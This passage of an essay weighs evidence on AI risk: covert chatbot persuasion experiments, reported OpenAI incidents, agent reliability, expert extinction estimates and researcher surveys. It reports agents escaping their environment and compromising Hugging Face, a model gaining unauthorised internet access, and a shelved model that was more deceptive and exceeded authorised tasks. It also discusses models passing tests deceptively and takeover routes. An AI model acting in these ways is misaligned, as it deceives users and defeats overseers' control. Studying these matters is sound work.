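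Influence that people do not notice seems to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. When the chatbot argued openly, a single conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

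This is reassuring about one common fear, that an assistant could quietly change its users' beliefs while helping them with other things. But the chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, so some users may have heard very few arguments. Small effects could also add up. The experiment does not show whether opinion would keep moving, but if it moved by 1 point every eight weeks, it would move by 6.5 points in a year, enough to decide many elections.

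Open persuasion has a larger effect, but people have to be willing to have the conversation. A campaign that could afford millions of such conversations might gain a lot from them, at least until its opponents did the same.

In both studies, the researchers decided what the AI should argue for. The results are therefore evidence about how much influence AI could give whoever controls it, which supports the fear that a small group could use AI to gain power. They are much weaker evidence that culture will stop serving people in general, because that would require AI systems to produce and pass on ideas largely among themselves, which neither study tested.

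### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In 2026, OpenAI had several problems of the kind the standard argument predicts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that some of the company's AI agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models.

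OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has built a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

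During that pause, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

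Deception and exceeding permissions are among the clearest early signs of misalignment, and these incidents are evidence that such behaviour occurs outside thought experiments. They are weaker evidence that an agent has a lasting goal. An agent might break out of its environment because it wants to survive and gain power, or because breaking out is the quickest way to finish its current task. If Amodei is right that training produces many kinds of strange behaviour, we would also expect incidents like these.

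The incidents are partly encouraging, because OpenAI noticed the problems and stopped. Despite heavy competitive pressure, it gave up 11 days of work on its best models and a planned release. That is more caution than Critch's story about boards that drop supervision would have led people to expect. But the delay was short, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Tests like OpenAI's could also miss a model that behaves well only when tested.

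People inside the companies describe the pressure that Critch predicts. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, warns of a real risk that AI's abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control. It adds that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. In September, Axios quoted a Treasury official who said the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

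Signing a statement takes little effort, and employees may overestimate the importance of their work. But they have little to gain from admitting that their employers cannot slow down alone, so their testimony deserves some weight.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has forecast a further stage in which "self-sovereign" AI agents would earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. If that happened, the main objection to Hendrycks's argument about natural selection would no longer apply, because people would no longer be selecting AIs the way breeders select animals.

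### The argument from unreliable agents

A system that often succeeds may still be unreliable. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts at a set of tasks. If it always completes the same 80 per cent of the tasks, its users can learn which ones to trust it with. But if every attempt at every task has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the agent's chance of completing any one task five times in a row is only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

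Rabanser and colleagues measured this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested whether 14 models behaved consistently, coped with small changes to a task, failed predictably and avoided serious damage when they failed. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. In October 2026 Skorburg argued that agents' unreliability lowers the risk of a takeover for now but not the risk of slower kinds of harm.

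The part about takeover resembles the argument in "The Hot Mess of AI" that a system which keeps losing track of its aim would struggle to carry out a long plan. This is a reasonable point about present systems, but attackers can fail many times and still succeed. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each of 500 independent attempts would have a better than 99 per cent chance of getting in. The compromise of Hugging Face shows that agents can gain unauthorised access without being reliable at everything. A takeover would be much harder than a break-in, because people would respond to the failed attempts and the system would have to keep what it had gained.

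The claim about slower harm holds for only some kinds of harm. Unreliable AI could make accumulating harm worse, since a hospital or a bank might adopt a cheap system despite its errors. People can also rely too heavily on advice that is wrong one time in 20, perhaps more easily than on advice that is wrong half the time. But full gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace nearly everyone, and a company that cannot trust its AI agents has to keep employees who can check them. Unreliability therefore protects people's jobs and influence for a while, just as it makes a takeover harder.

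That protection is probably temporary. Developers have replaced many of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, and customers will pay a great deal for agents they do not have to supervise.

### What experts' probabilities measure

Experts look at roughly the same evidence and reach very different estimates, partly because they are estimating different things. In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. By doom he meant the destruction of almost everything he values, which could happen without extinction, for example if people survived only as poor digital copies that nobody ever ran.

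Duvenaud's figure also covers more than gradual disempowerment. He said that in the most likely future, people lose influence gradually for a while and then either fail at alignment or suffer a much faster takeover.

Most of the estimate also depends on a value judgement. Duvenaud expects competition to replace humans with beings that care about growth and nothing important. Wiblin asked what his estimate would be if he thought a busy future full of such intelligent beings was good, and Duvenaud lowered it to 5 or 10 per cent. The lower figure covered the chance that a single stable power would take control and impose the wrong values forever. Two people could therefore agree completely about what will happen and still give estimates more than 60 percentage points apart.

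Davidson thinks that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power. This is a ratio, so the probability depends on his estimates for the other outcomes. If he put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 20 per cent, for instance, the chance of one with solved alignment would be about 2 per cent. The gap between him and Duvenaud is smaller than it looks, because Duvenaud's 70 to 80 per cent includes futures that Davidson would count as misalignment. They still disagree about whether competition would remove the last people in charge.

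Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He gave the estimate after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. It covers a much narrower outcome than Duvenaud's estimate, over a much shorter time. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every decade, the total risk by 2100 would be about 54 per cent, but there is no particular reason to expect that, since people might solve the problem or make it worse.

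Other well-known estimates are harder to interpret. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman cites two higher figures in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

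| Expert | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud | 70–80% | Almost everything he values destroyed | By 2100 | None |
| Duvenaud | 5–10% | The same, if a competitive non-human future counts as good | By 2100 | None |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | All humans killed | Within a decade | None |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not given | None |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | None |
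| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | Not given | None |
| Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Averaging these figures would make no sense. Williams's estimate might be compatible with a low overall risk if he expected governments to act, while Amodei's could include disasters that humanity would recover from.

Some experts do not separate the routes to catastrophe, or have changed their minds about them. In an essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote that disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, whether they came quickly or slowly. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano, whose best-known scenarios are slow, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss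 of control "in the very near term".

Experts cannot check their forecasts of existential catastrophe against past cases, because there has never been one. Those whose numbers get into the news are also more likely than others to hold extreme views. These estimates are mainly useful as evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, and much less so for judging whether the risk is 10 per cent or 50 per cent.

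### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach people who never appear in the news. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. In its 2023 survey, half of those who answered gave at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' objection that asking about extinction this way encourages people to treat it as a serious possibility. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show which outcome researchers had in mind.

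A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named AI that gets out of control and threatens human existence (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Fifty-four per cent thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9 per cent thought the opposite (Tech Brew, 2025). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, their paper on the survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise surveys that ask researchers for probabilities.

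The two results are compatible. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. People also tend to name only one or two worries in answer to an open question. The 3 per cent figure therefore shows that existential risk was seldom researchers' main worry, but not that the other 97 per cent dismissed it.

Neither survey had a high response rate, so both could also have attracted an unusual group of people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the group's methods by comparing its 15 per cent response rate in 2023 with the London survey's 4 per cent. The London team collected its answers in the summer of 2024, before companies released models that reason at length, so its results describe researchers' views of a much weaker technology.

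Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could favour this because they worry about job losses or concentrated power, without expecting extinction. The earlier surveys used different questions, so the result does not show how much opinion has changed.

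The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts to suppose that AI advances rapidly by 2030. Under that assumption, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of catastrophic risk to AI if progress was rapid, and about 30 per cent if it was slow.

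Some forecasters who gave AI a large share reasoned that it is becoming so involved in every possible disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others rejected that premise and gave AI a smaller share. They disagree partly about what counts as a disaster caused by AI. If AI-generated forgeries helped to start a nuclear war, someone who accepts Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis would blame AI for much of it, while someone thinking only of a takeover would classify it as a nuclear disaster.
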